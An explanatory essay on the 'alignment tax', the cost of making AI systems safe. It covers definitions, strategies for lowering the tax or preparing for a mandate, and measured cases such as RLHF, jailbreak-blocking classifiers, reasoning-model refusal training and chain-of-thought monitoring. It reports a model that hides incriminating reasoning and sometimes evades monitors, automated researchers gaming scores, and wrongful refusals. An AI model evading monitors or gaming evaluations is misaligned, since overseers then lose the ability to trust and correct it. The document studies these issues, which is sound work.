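# Lowering the alignment tax or preparing costly safety methods for a mandate

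## What an alignment tax is, and two strategies for dealing with it

An alignment tax is the extra researcher time, computing power and money needed to build an aligned AI system instead of an otherwise similar unaligned one, plus any resulting loss in the system's other abilities. A system is aligned, as the term is used here, when it is trying to do what the people responsible for it want. Developers who accept this tax compete with developers who may not, so its size affects whether anyone will use an alignment method once it exists.

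The alignment tax entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's discussion, counts developer time, extra computing power ("compute") and decreased performance, so much of the tax isn't money. The entry also describes two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and no system at all. Alignment is then impossible in practice, even if it might be possible in theory. Real systems presumably fall in between.

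That leaves a lot of room, and researchers draw the boundary of the term in different places. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), a paper on training methods, has one of the narrowest definitions, a difference between two test scores:

tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model after it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which deals with AI systems built to comply with the law, instead counts technical, financial and procedural burdens as the tax. A lengthy review before release counts under this definition but not under the one based on test scores. The paper also allows that the tax could be below zero, which it calls an "alignment subsidy" (more commonly called a negative alignment tax).

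Some definitions of an alignment tax assume that the loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a safety tax, the usual synonym, as a sacrifice of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" bring. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming an unavoidable loss. It seems better to leave that assumption out of the definition, because experiments can show whether a given method reduces performance.

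### From added time to a tax

In 2017, before the idea had this name, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page on Arbital, a site for explaining technical ideas. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with human-level ability across most fields.) Yudkowsky compared two projects with the same ideas about AI and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. He claimed that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes two years, the careful one needs at least three. If the reckless project takes four years or more, the careful one needs at least two extra years.

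His reasons came mostly from other kinds of engineering. He wrote that NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects, at 100 times the usual cost per line. A space probe needs far more checking than a machine on the ground because nobody can repair it after launch. He also listed steps that would slow a careful AI project: building tools to monitor the system, having people approve its major actions, and investigating surprises instead of patching the system until it seems to run. On his account, alignment could be easy in theory and still make a project take 50% longer in practice.

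Analogies like these can't show how much extra time is needed, and Yudkowsky chose them to support a conclusion he already held. But they do make it hard to believe that none is needed. A new kind of system that has to work the first time, under conditions its builders could not fully test, usually takes longer to build than one that is allowed to fail.

Two years later, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, named this cost. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the first recorded use to his 2019 talk "Current work in AI alignment" and notes that he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano was thinking less about delay than about lost capability. He said there may be some tension between making an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and making one that is capable, and he described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

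In the talk, Christiano split the problem of making AI go well into making AI competent, making it aligned, and coping with its effects on the world. The alignment tax falls under the second part, and the two ways to deal with it are to pay it or to reduce it. Christiano (2019) posted the talk's main slide in *AI alignment landscape*, and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarised the talk in his Alignment Newsletter in April 2020.

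Paying the tax means getting AI developers to accept it. One can convince important actors to care about alignment, or set up agreements that make it easier for them to pay together. Shah's example of such an agreement is the OpenAI Charter, the company's published statement of principles. A developer persuaded to pay alone may lose customers to one who doesn't pay, whereas a good agreement imposes the same tax on both.

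Reducing the tax is a task for technical research, and Christiano saw two approaches. Researchers can make the algorithms they already know how to align more competent, or they can learn how to align the algorithms developers already use. He worked on the second approach and hoped to find a general way to transform a whole class of algorithms, such as deep reinforcement learning, so that any improvement to the ordinary version carries over to the aligned one. Without such a method, researchers would have to reduce the tax again after every advance in capabilities.

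### Performance, development and time

"Cost" still covers several different things here. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, separated them in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is a loss of capability, where the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one. OpenAI saw this while training the first version of InstructGPT, a variant of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation.

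A development tax is the labour, compute and money that go into aligning a model before anyone uses it. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that this tax for InstructGPT came to 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. He added that most of that effort does not depend on model size, so aligning a language model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar amount of work.

A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. OpenAI aligned InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Staff first collect prompts and example answers and train the model on the examples. People then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model trains against those predictions. Finally, people evaluate the result. This took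 about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike was writing, OpenAI could get a pretty good model in three months because it could reuse data and code. He didn't expect the saving to last, because the same pipeline won't be enough once models do work that people struggle to judge.

The split is useful because developers bear the development tax once for each model, while users bear the performance tax every time they use it. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch to another company's model.

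Leike also described a case in which a much larger tax would be tolerable. Suppose a company uses AI systems to do alignment research on its next model, and before any tax this research would take compute worth 1% of that model's development cost. A 1,000% tax adds ten times the original amount, so the research bill rises from 1% to 11% of the development cost. That is a lot of money, but the project could still be viable because the research system doesn't compete for customers. Leike added that the next model's own performance tax must not be much higher than the last one's, or the taxes would compound from generation to generation. Delays would still be harmful because alignment research has to keep pace with capabilities.

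### Turning lost performance into compute

A three-point drop on a test is hard to compare with a salary bill, so Leike proposed measuring a performance tax by the extra compute needed to make up for the loss. If an aligned model needs T% more compute while answering to match the unaligned model's performance, its tax is T%.

Leike's examples use best-of-*n*, in which the model writes *n* answers and some procedure picks the best. If the aligned model always needs the best of two answers to match its rival, it uses twice the compute, and the tax is 100%. In his other example, the model needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks and a single answer on the rest. Total compute is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original, so the tax is 30%. Leike multiplied 4 by 10% and got 40%, which, as a reader pointed out, counts the first answer on the hard tasks as an extra. In general, if a share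 *f* of tasks needs *n* answers each and the rest need one, the tax is *f* × (*n* − 1).

Many models now write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before answering. A safety method that lengthens this reasoning, or has a second model read it for signs of trouble, adds to the running cost in much the same way as generating a second answer does.

Extra sampling can't make up for every loss in performance. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses, and Leike counts this as a performance tax. But if a model reliably refuses a legitimate request, sampling it more times will not help.

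Choosing a baseline is also difficult. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) compares an aligned system with "an equivalent but unaligned system", but it is not obvious which system that is. A raw language model, trained only on internet text, is hard to use because it hasn't been trained to help users, so almost any assistant looks good beside it. A developer deciding whether to adopt one more safety method would instead compare the same helpful assistant with and without that method, and the tax may then look considerably larger.

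### Lowering the tax, or preparing for a mandate

Whether a developer adopts a safety method depends on how much usefulness the method sacrifices and on the developer's safety budget, which is the most usefulness it will give up for safety without being required to. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two ways to get more safety from a developer acting voluntarily. Better techniques provide more safety for each unit of usefulness given up, and a larger budget means the developer gives up more usefulness. With a large enough budget, a developer might decide not to train or deploy a model at all.

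The budget is enough if it covers the required tax, which is the cost of the cheapest known method that is safe enough at a given level of capability. This cost can change as capabilities grow, as Owen Cotton-Barratt explains in *Safety tax functions* (2024). He plots the investment that a technology needs in safety against the investment already made in its capabilities. The curve can flatten once someone finds a solution, as with fire-resistant building materials, or keep rising, as with computer security. Cotton-Barratt expects a peak at some point on the curve and guesses that its height matters most. If the world never has to spend more than 0.1% as much on safety as on capabilities, coordination should be fairly easy, but a peak of a thousand times as much would take "very serious coordination".

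What counts as "safe enough" also depends on how much risk we choose to tolerate. Each level of tolerated risk has its own curve, and for AI these curves may be far apart, because we may have little idea how hard the problem is. Two people who agree on the alignment tax of every known method can still disagree about how large a tax is required.

Suppose three competing developers will accept increases in running costs of up to 5%, 10% and 20% for safety, and the cheapest adequate method adds 30%. This is a high-tax method because its cost exceeds all three safety budgets, so none of the developers will use it voluntarily.

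One strategy is to lower the tax. Researchers improve the method, or look for a substitute, until the tax is low enough that developers adopt the result voluntarily. Cutting the tax from 30% to 8% would bring in two of the three companies. The third would be the one least willing to spend on safety, which is worrying if a single careless developer can do great harm. *Ten people on the inside*, by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, recommends this kind of work for a world in which only a few staff at an AI company are pushing for safety, and urges research now on techniques that need only a small budget. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, also present their method as one with a low tax. A developer adds documents about well-behaved AI systems to its training data, without changing the model's design or the training algorithm.

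The other strategy leaves the 30% roughly where it is and prepares for a mandate that would make all three companies bear it. A mandate is a binding requirement to use a method or reach a safety standard, set by law or by an enforceable agreement. By the time it arrives, researchers need to have developed and tested a method, and estimated its cost, thoroughly enough that developers can apply it soon afterward. A promising idea in a paper is not ready if it would take three more years to make it work on a large model.

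This argument is more common in writing about AI policy than in writing about technical methods. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests drafting blueprints for regulation that is not politically feasible today, in case an AI incident changes political attitudes. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that pauses, deployment restrictions and mandatory oversight may be open to discussion only after a concrete failure. The case for preparation also applies to engineering, because if a law required safety measures that nobody had built, developers could do little to comply except halt.

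Preparing for a mandate doesn't fit neatly into Christiano's scheme, in which technical research reduces the tax, while persuasion and agreements help to pay it. This preparation is technical research that helps to pay the tax, and the resulting methods will be useful only if other people's political efforts succeed or if events persuade people instead.

A mandate also differs from a very large safety budget. A developer that sincerely cares about safety will spend its own budget on whatever reduces risk most for the money. A legislature has to choose measures in advance, partly by what outsiders can verify, and companies will lobby over the wording. Redwood Research points out that the measures that are easiest to demand may not offer the best trade-off between safety and usefulness. A mandate may therefore require something other than the costly method researchers have prepared, a risk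 that mostly doesn't apply to cheaper methods.

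## How large alignment taxes are and how they have been reduced

OpenAI removed most of InstructGPT's performance tax with a fairly simple change to training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that after RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on tests including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely ending to a short passage), and a French-to-English translation test.

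RLHF does nothing to preserve skills that its training prompts don't require. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also trained the model during RLHF to predict ordinary text from its pretraining data. This greatly reduced the loss of skills, and human raters liked the model's answers as much as before.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike describes the regressions as "mostly but not entirely mitigated", and later remedies also seem to have left some loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* cites a comparison of several remedies in which model merging did best but still left a slight loss. Merging blends the weights of the model from before and after alignment training.

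The ratings are as important as the test scores because a developer can remove a performance tax by aligning the model less. A lower tax is an improvement only if the model stays at least as safe. InstructGPT roughly meets this condition, but many comparisons don't, because a new version of a safety method usually changes both the performance tax and the level of protection.

It is also unclear how much the original losses would have mattered to customers. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public test sets don't reflect how people use the model. Of the customer prompts they classified, 45.6% asked for open-ended writing, and only 2.6% asked a question about a supplied text, which is the task SQuAD tests. Benchmarks can therefore overstate an alignment tax, though they can also fail to detect one.

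### Screening conversations for misuse

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has since reduced the compute added by its constitutional classifiers from about 24% to about 1%. These classifiers are models that screen conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Safety training alone doesn't reliably prevent such help, because users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the training. A universal jailbreak works on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

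*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system. Its "constitution" is a list of plain-English rules that separate acceptable from unacceptable content. For instance, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of both kinds, and the researchers train two classifiers on them. One screens the user's prompt, and the other scores Claude's answer as it is written, after each token (a word or part of one), so it can stop an answer partway through.

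The paper covers two versions of this system. Human testers attacked a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and tested it automatically. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude on its own. It also added 23.7% to the compute for running the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that came with the paper, draws the same distinction between the versions. The 23.7% figure therefore applies to the version that passed automated tests, and the prototype that withstood human testers had a higher overhead.

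Most of this overhead comes from running a second language model over the same text. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to screen conversations with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% overhead. The post also describes a classifier that reuses the computations the main model has already done on the conversation. Such a classifier may need only about one extra layer's worth of compute.

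In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a new system partly on this idea. The old system judged prompts and answers separately, but some harmful answers look innocent without the prompt. They first replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the answer in the context of the prompt. Testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per query, but screening took 50% more compute.

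The next design was a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a large classifier for a decision. A flag from the small classifier triggers this second check rather than a refusal, so the small classifier can raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the small one, at about a third of its size, uses about 0.33. Sending 10% of conversations onward adds 0.1, for an average of about 0.43 units per conversation, over three-quarters of which is used by the small classifier.

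The cascade, newer underlying models and a more efficient pipeline together cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The updated large classifier alone cut it by a factor of three. Much of the saving therefore came from general engineering progress, which lowers a safety tax as a side effect.

To make the screening itself cheaper, Cunningham and colleagues turned to linear probes. As Claude generates text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A probe takes the activations at each token, multiplies them by learned weights and turns the sum into a probability of harm:

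p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W and b are the values the probe learns, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For a model with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

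Training such a probe is difficult because the labels describe whole conversations, while the probe has to score an answer before it is finished. The same harmless opening can lead to a harmful or harmless ending, so ordinary training would pull the probe's score for the opening towards 50%. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave more weight in training to the tokens it scored as most likely to be harmful. Probes without these two changes let more jailbreaks through.

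In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Their errors overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers, so the average beats either score alone.

| System | Screening compute (old system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries | Refusals on real traffic |
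|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, rerun | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

If the old system added 23.7% to running costs, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives a similar figure for the new overhead, roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of running a larger model. But the researchers' direct comparison of the screening systems leaves little doubt that the cost fell a great deal.

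Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness. At the old system's rate, they would have found three or four. One discovery is too few to establish how much safer the new system is, but it would be surprising if it were much less safe. The test questions and the payments to testers changed along the way, and expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with a lot of effort. On balance, this looks like a real reduction in the alignment tax at a fixed level of safety, for one narrow kind of safety. The classifiers guard against people misusing Claude for weapons, whether or not Claude itself is aligned.

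Lowering the running costs also took development work. The paper has 29 authors, and testing the final system alone took over 1,700 hours. That work is probably worthwhile for a company with enormous traffic, but a small developer might find the older, simpler design cheaper overall.

### Refusals that benchmarks miss

Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. When Cunningham and colleagues reran the old system, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The rerun is probably the fairer baseline because the researchers tuned the old system much as they tuned its successors. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier or the cascade, so some of the reduction in compute may have come from accepting more refusals.

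Ordinary capability tests would show none of this, because they cover maths, general knowledge and similar topics that a weapons classifier is not designed to block. A model can refuse a toxicologist's legitimate question and still keep its full score.

Even the average refusal rate can be misleading. Five refusals in 10,000 requests is negligible for someone who uses Claude to write emails, but such refusals presumably cluster among people who work in chemistry and biology. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though they had set the probe and classifiers to the same refusal rate on general conversations. The refusal rate among legitimate requests close to the forbidden subjects would be a better measure of this tax.

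Developers can sometimes reduce wrongful refusals and harmful answers together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable public model, produces fewer of both than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview gives no refusal rates, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

### Filtering the training data

A classifier adds to the cost of running a model every time someone uses it. A developer can instead pay once to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data.

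In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Their filter first searches each document for a list of technical terms and keeps those with fewer than two, which make up about 92% of the pretraining data. A small classifier can then check the rest and remove what looks dangerous. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the model's training compute.

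Running the classifier takes compute, but it keeps useful text in the training data. In the last phase of training, deleting every document with enough listed terms removed 9.36% of the data. Deleting only those documents that the classifier also flagged removed 4.96%.

The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. This looks like progress, because an older filtering experiment by Ngo and colleagues (2021), which Ouyang and colleagues mention, slightly reduced the model's ability to predict text. The filtered models also resisted learning the missing subject when the researchers deliberately trained them on 300 million tokens of it, and they did so for more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

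I expect the 0.83% to shrink for larger models, because the compute needed for filtering grows with the amount of text, while the compute needed for training grows with both the amount of text and the size of the model. The loss of useful knowledge is harder to predict. The term "unrelated abilities" excludes the biology that the filter removes, which some people need for legitimate work. The test models were also small and far from the state of the art, so we can't tell from them whether a leading model would perform worse without the deleted documents.

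Filtering also does not replace the classifiers, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. A developer who wants to guard against these routes as well would need both methods, though on these figures the combined tax would still be only a few per cent.

### Reasoning models that lose their reasoning

Retraining a model to refuse harmful requests can impose a far larger alignment tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They trained an open model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times.

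They did this with two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain pairs harmful questions with long chains of thought. They then measured the average score on three maths and science tests, and the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

| Stage of training | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
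| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.9 points, leaving it below where it was before the model was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7.1 points, but it improved safety much less than DirectRefusal did. The SafeChain model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions.

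We can't tell from these figures which dataset has the lower tax at a fixed level of safety. To find out, one could stop training with DirectRefusal once harmful answers fell to 30.8%, and then compare the reasoning scores. Perhaps this shorter training would lower the reasoning score by less than 7.1 points.

In one case, the alignment tax brought no safety benefit. When Huang and colleagues used SafeChain on another model, LIMO32B, its score on a hard science test fell by 8 points, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

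The 30.9-point loss is not a general estimate of how much safety training harms reasoning models. DirectRefusal training took only ten minutes on eight high-end chips, so its development tax was close to zero, but its performance tax was very large. Five passes through 1,000 nearly identical short thoughts may well teach a model to stop thinking. One of the three tests also has only 30 questions, so individual scores are noisy. And the researchers added safety after the reasoning training, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek says that it trained its R1 model for harmlessness and better reasoning in the same stage.

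Researchers have since tried gentler methods. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several, including special safety datasets and a technique that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. *SAVeR²* (2026) first trains the model on examples of reasoning about safety, then selects training questions of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with rewards that can be checked automatically.

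*SAVeR²* measures the tax much like the narrow definition, which compares two test scores. Neither measure includes safety, and a method that left the model unchanged would have a tax of zero. The tax is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how much safer the model became.

### Keeping the chain of thought informative

A second model, the monitor, can read the first model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but this works only as long as the reasoning reveals what that model is doing.

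OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour and measures it with 13 evaluations. Some of these give the model a hint and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer chains were generally easier to monitor.

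A large model does more computation for each token it writes, so it may solve a problem with little visible reasoning. A smaller model that thinks for longer can reach about the same capability and leave a fuller record of its reasoning, which could make it easier to monitor. OpenAI tested this idea on a family of models that spanned a hundredfold range of pretraining compute.

The smaller model needs more compute in total, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax. The post also uses the term for a small loss of capability. A developer with spare compute could use it for more reasoning from the large model. Using it on the smaller model instead gives a slightly less capable result that is much easier to monitor.

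OpenAI doesn't give a single percentage for either version of the tax, and the size depends on which models and how much reasoning one compares. It trained each model only once and didn't count the extra time users would spend waiting. Asking the model follow-up questions and monitoring the reasoning behind its replies may take less compute, since this is done only when someone wants a closer look, but the results so far are preliminary.

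Nine months later, this tax seems to have gone up. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's public tool use for misalignment, "with significant compute cost", but doesn't say how much compute this takes.

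The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more worrying detail from Astra's system card, the technical report released with the model. Monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths". Longer reasoning used to be the way to increase monitorability. If Astra reveals less at most lengths, each extra token adds less monitorability, and some levels may be unreachable however long the model reasons.

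OpenAI's case for releasing Astra anyway is that it misbehaves less than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of better behaviour when the model is also harder to monitor.

An alignment tax can rise when the alternative to a safety method improves, even if the method itself stays the same. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a more efficient design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before it writes anything. The safety experts it interviewed feared that competitors would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own. A developer who wanted to keep readable reasoning would then have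 to give up the efficiency gain, which would be part of the tax. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

Not every new design has this effect. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma with a variant that writes text in blocks instead of one token at a time. The variant's chains of thought were shorter, which would normally make them harder to monitor, but monitors did about equally well on both models. The researchers still suspect that the variant sometimes reasons in ways that don't show up in the text.

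### Can automation lower the development tax?

Much of the development tax is skilled labour, and AI systems are starting to do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems in small open models. The problems included deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

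For each problem, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several safety tests, and the AI researchers shared their findings before trying again. The rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or training on test data.

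The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a test that the AI researchers had never seen, and mostly kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and the best automated method did better on all seven. It overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

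An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour and a human $150. The total costs were closer, because a full run used five AI researchers for two days (5 × 48 × $4 = $960), while the human work took eight hours ($1,200). If the run stopped after 6.4 hours, it would cost about $130. These figures exclude the chips used for training and testing. The automated result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, whereas the people had only one.

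The performance tax of these methods was low, but the check for it was loose. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the confidence interval for its score on general knowledge, school maths or instruction-following fell entirely below the original model's. This check could miss small losses in those areas and losses of any size in others.

In a test closer to what an AI company would need, they also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best dataset brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That dataset contained about 2,400 examples, whereas Meta's Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons.

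This takes less work but doesn't achieve quite the same safety. A gap of seven points remains, and Anthropic's full training has to address many more than ten problems. The researchers also don't know whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Still, if a few thousand well-chosen examples can produce most of the improvement, this part of the development tax could fall substantially.

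The method depends on good tests, which people still had to build and validate. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly AI researchers resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. The team expects slower progress on problems that appear only when a model works for days, since each experiment would take much longer.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, discuss research that has no such tests. Much alignment work requires judgement that is hard to supervise, and they argue that automated research of this kind could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developer would then wrongly believe that the next model was aligned. The development tax would appear to have fallen, but only because the developer had unknowingly achieved less safety.

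## Methods claimed to make AI systems both safer and more capable

A safety method has a negative alignment tax if it makes an AI system more capable or useful as well as safer. The safeguards described so far add about 1% or more to a developer's compute, and a company that cared only about its product would leave them out. The same company would adopt a method with a negative tax without being persuaded or compelled.

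In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argued that researchers should look for methods that make AI systems both safer and more capable. In its view, more capable AI is worth so much money that companies will keep building it, so a plan that depends on them stopping is unrealistic. Competing companies adopt whatever clearly improves their systems, and some alignment techniques do, so AE Studio expected those techniques to spread without help. In the best case it could imagine, a technique would eliminate existential risk and also improve capabilities so much that nobody could compete without it.

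The first steps are plausible, since AI companies copy each other's successful techniques. People mostly disagree about how many alignment techniques improve a system, what the system should be compared with, and whether the improvement is a good thing. AE Studio accepted that developers would still have to choose between performance and safety in some cases, and claimed only that certain techniques let them give up less of one to get the other. It also thought it unwise to advance capabilities before a robust technique of this kind exists.

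AE Studio surveyed over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, and about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid any alignment work that has some chance of advancing capabilities. Both statements are very strong, so a researcher could reject them and still expect nearly every alignment method to carry some alignment tax.

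In 2025 AE Studio made the argument to policymakers in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, which compares aligned AI to renewable energy. Solar power cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas, switched to renewable energy because it was cheaper and its price was more stable. AE Studio expects aligned AI to win customers in a similar way, and proposes that governments speed this up with grants, compute credits and preferential contracts. AE Studio's version for conservative readers, *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, uses the F-16 fighter as its example instead of solar power.

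The solar analogy is weaker than it looks. A solar farm and a gas plant sell the same product, so the cheaper one can replace the other. But an alignment technique is usually one ingredient of an AI system, and the developer can combine it with techniques that only add capability.

One reader of *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* worried that companies would collect alignment subsidies for capabilities work by calling it safety. AE Studio's list of ten promising techniques shows how easily this could happen. At least three of them seem to be ways of getting better answers in maths, common-sense reasoning or planning, and AE Studio mentions no separate test of their safety. In one, a model generates, recombines and refines its own answers until it finds a good one. The list also includes model merging, discussed earlier, which reduces the alignment tax of RLHF but doesn't make it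 negative.

### Gains from human feedback

AE Studio's main example is RLHF. Companies with little apparent interest in alignment use it because it makes a better product, and some of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters. Paid workers talked to a model and chose between two answers at each turn. They chose the more helpful answer for the helpfulness data, but for the harmlessness data they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, so that the model could learn what to avoid. The researchers trained the preference model for RLHF on both sets of choices.

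The researchers then tested general abilities such as question answering and common sense. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than the raw language models they started from when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about equally well when it contained a few. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters got worse. Large models that had already trained on code also became better at programming, although the feedback contained no code.

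A worked example shows a model without RLHF what kind of answer the tester wants. RLHF may supply much the same information in advance, which would explain why its advantage disappeared once examples were available. The gain therefore looks more like better use of existing abilities than the addition of new ones. Bai and colleagues similarly suggest that gains in programming came from better instruction-following. The distinction may not matter much to customers, because an ability that is hard to elicit is of little use to them.

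The 10-billion figure is not a reliable threshold. All the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better. The format of the multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Size alone doesn't prevent a large tax either, since the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model lost 30.9 points after refusal training.

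OpenAI's results with InstructGPT look even more favourable, despite the benchmark losses described earlier. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers also contained made-up information roughly half as often as GPT-3's.

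Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the small model takes less than 1% as much compute to run as GPT-3. If it is as good for customers, Leike's measure gives an alignment tax of about −99%. However, that figure depends on comparing InstructGPT with a model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

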